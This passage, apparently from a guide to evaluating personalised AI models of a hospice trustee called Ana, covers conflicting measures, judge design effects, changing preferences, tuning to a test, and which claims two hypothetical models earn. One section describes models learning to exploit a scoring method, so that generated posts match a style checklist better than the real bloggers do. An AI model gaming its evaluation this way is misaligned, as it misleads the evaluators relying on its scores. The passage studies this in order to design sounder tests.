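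| Choices that set style against values | Which of the two the model follows | Copied style | Good sense may still explain the matches | About fifty pairs to write and check |
| Edited records | Which information the answers depend on | Good sense and, on new topics, recall of stated opinions | An edit may change more than intended | Moderate, but high for a fine-tuned model |

No row rules out every rival explanation. The most informative combination for the money is probably held-out choices with a retest, choices that pit style against values and on which Ana departs from the usual answer, and a reversal of her priority in the records. A judge and a style metric are cheap to add, but an evaluator shouldn't let them override the choice results.

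### When the results conflict

Campbell and Fiske list three reasons why two measures of the same trait might disagree. Both may be poor, one may be measuring something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. For example, Ana might put patients first when spending the hospice's money but not when spending her own. A model that predicts her votes but not her personal donations would then have learned something narrower than "she puts patients first", and both results would be correct. To find out which explanation applies, the evaluator can add a third method, such as asking her to divide a real sum between two charities. If the result agrees with her donations and not her votes, the setting probably matters.

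Sometimes results conflict because of how the tests were designed. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models judged whether answers were correct. More detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, though accuracy rarely changed much. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most lenient markers differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though all agreed with human markers about equally well. If one team reports 8 out of 10 for Model A and another reports 6 for Model B, the difference may be entirely due to the judges, so the same version of the same judge has to score both models.

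Test conversations can also differ in how much information they contain. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that a user profile helps less once the conversation itself has revealed what the user wants. A model of Ana might therefore gain a lot from her records when the chair sends a one-line question, but almost nothing when the chair forwards a long thread in which she has already complained about galas.

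### When the person changes

Suppose that in spring Ana answers 40questions by choosing between care and publicity, and she chooses care on 34. In autumn, after the hospice has lost a large grant, she chooses care on only 22. She switched from care to publicity on 14 questions and from publicity to care on 2. If these switches were ordinary slips, equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Ana's priorities have probably changed, or the loss of the grant has changed what she thinks publicity can do for patients. Asking for her reasons should help tell which.

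A model trained on her records up to spring might match 30 of her spring answers and 21 of her autumn ones. The spring score is the fairer test of what the model learned from her records, but the decision to use it now should depend on the autumn score. An evaluator who had only the autumn answers might wrongly conclude that the training method had failed.

Giving the model the date may not be enough to fix this. Zhang and Ma gave digital twins the date and news of the COVID-19 pandemic, then had them predict people's answers from that period. The models usually identified the dates and events, but their accuracy barely changed. For one model, it stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 in every version of the prompt. Ana's model would need her new decisions, and the verdict on it should include a date.

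### Tuning a model to the test

A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score will overestimate how good it is. If twenty versions each have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the best score on a 50-question test would be about 82% by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. *Measuring what Matters* warns that a whole field can overfit to a popular benchmark in this way, as researchers keep the methods that do well on it.

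To fix this, the evaluator can set aside some of Ana's choices and use them once, after the developer has finished. But Ana has made only twenty decisions in five years that required her to give something up, so setting some aside is a significant loss of data, and the evaluator may have to write new questions instead.

Tuning can also teach a model to exploit the scoring method. If a model scores higher than the real person on resemblance to that person, it has learned to satisfy the test. In Sawant's study of bloggers, a judge listed five style traits for each blogger and checked whether new posts had them. One personalisation method worked in much the same way, by having a language model describe the blogger's style and then write from the description. Its posts had 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts had 43%.

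Before using any set of questions, the evaluator should check whether a simple program can find the right answers from features such as length and punctuation. Chen and colleagues found that such a program could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets used to validate judges. Removing one cue can create another. One dataset was designed so that the better answer was never the longer one, and as a result, picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

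### What Models A and B have earned

Chen and colleagues note that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. The same result can support a modest claim about Ana's model and fail to support an ambitious one. Four claims are worth distinguishing:

1. It writes like Ana. This requires a style score near that of her own unseen messages and well above those of other trustees.
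2. It predicts her familiar choices. It has to beat an unpersonalised model and a stereotype on held-out decisions like those in her records.
3. It predicts her new trade-offs. It has to do the same on unfamiliar subjects, whatever the wording, including cases where she departs from the usual answer, and its answers have to change when the evaluator reverses her priority.
4. It is fit to decide for her within stated limits. This also requires a trial on real business, with planted errors and a record of how much harm its mistakes would have done.

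The results can support the claim about new trade-offs even if the model writes nothing like Ana. The table gives invented results for Models A and B. Ana agrees with the unpersonalised model on 30 of the 60 new trade-offs and disagrees on the other 30.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Unpersonalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (0 = other trustees, 1 = Ana) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Familiar choices, worded as in her records | 82 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
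| Judge's value rating, original wording | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Judge's value rating, neutral wording | 5.2 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Trustees mistake its reply for Ana's | 44% | 12% | 9% |
| Ana approves its drafts | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| New trade-offs, her option in both wordings | 15 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Answers changed by reversing her priority, minus re-run | 2 of 100 | 40 of 100 | – |

Model A writes so much like Ana that the trustees can hardly tell its replies from hers. It also predicts her choices in familiar cases, but only when the patient-care proposals are the blunt ones. On new trade-offs, it does worse than a model given no information about her. The judge's high rating is not good evidence that Model A learned her values, because the rating fell by almost three points when the replies were rewritten in neutral wording.

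Ana's equal approval of the two models is misleading too. Suppose she approves 98% of Model A's right decisions and half of its planted wrong ones, which sound just like her. She approves 95% of Model B's right decisions and a fifth of its wrong ones. Then about 71% of Model A's decisions are right and about 85% of Model B's, by the earlier formula for endorsement rates.

The results support the claim about new trade-offs for Model B, at least between care and publicity. It matched Ana on 27 of the 30 questions where she gives the usual answer and on 18 of the 30 where she doesn't. Compared with the unpersonalised model, it gained 18 matches and lost 3, which would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time. Reversing her priority also changed many of its answers, so it is using the information about her in her records. Nobody has tested it on choices involving her own money or her family,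 so the claim shouldn't extend to them.

Model B isn't yet fit to decide for Ana. It got 12 of the 30 unusual cases wrong, and those are the decisions where she most needs a model of her own rather than an ordinary chatbot. It might still be allowed to do something narrower, such as approve ward purchases under £500 that the board can reverse, and refer everything else to her. Even that would take a long trial. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n decisions, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 2%, Model B would need about 150 purchases in a row without a serious mistake, or fifteen weeks at ten purchases a week.
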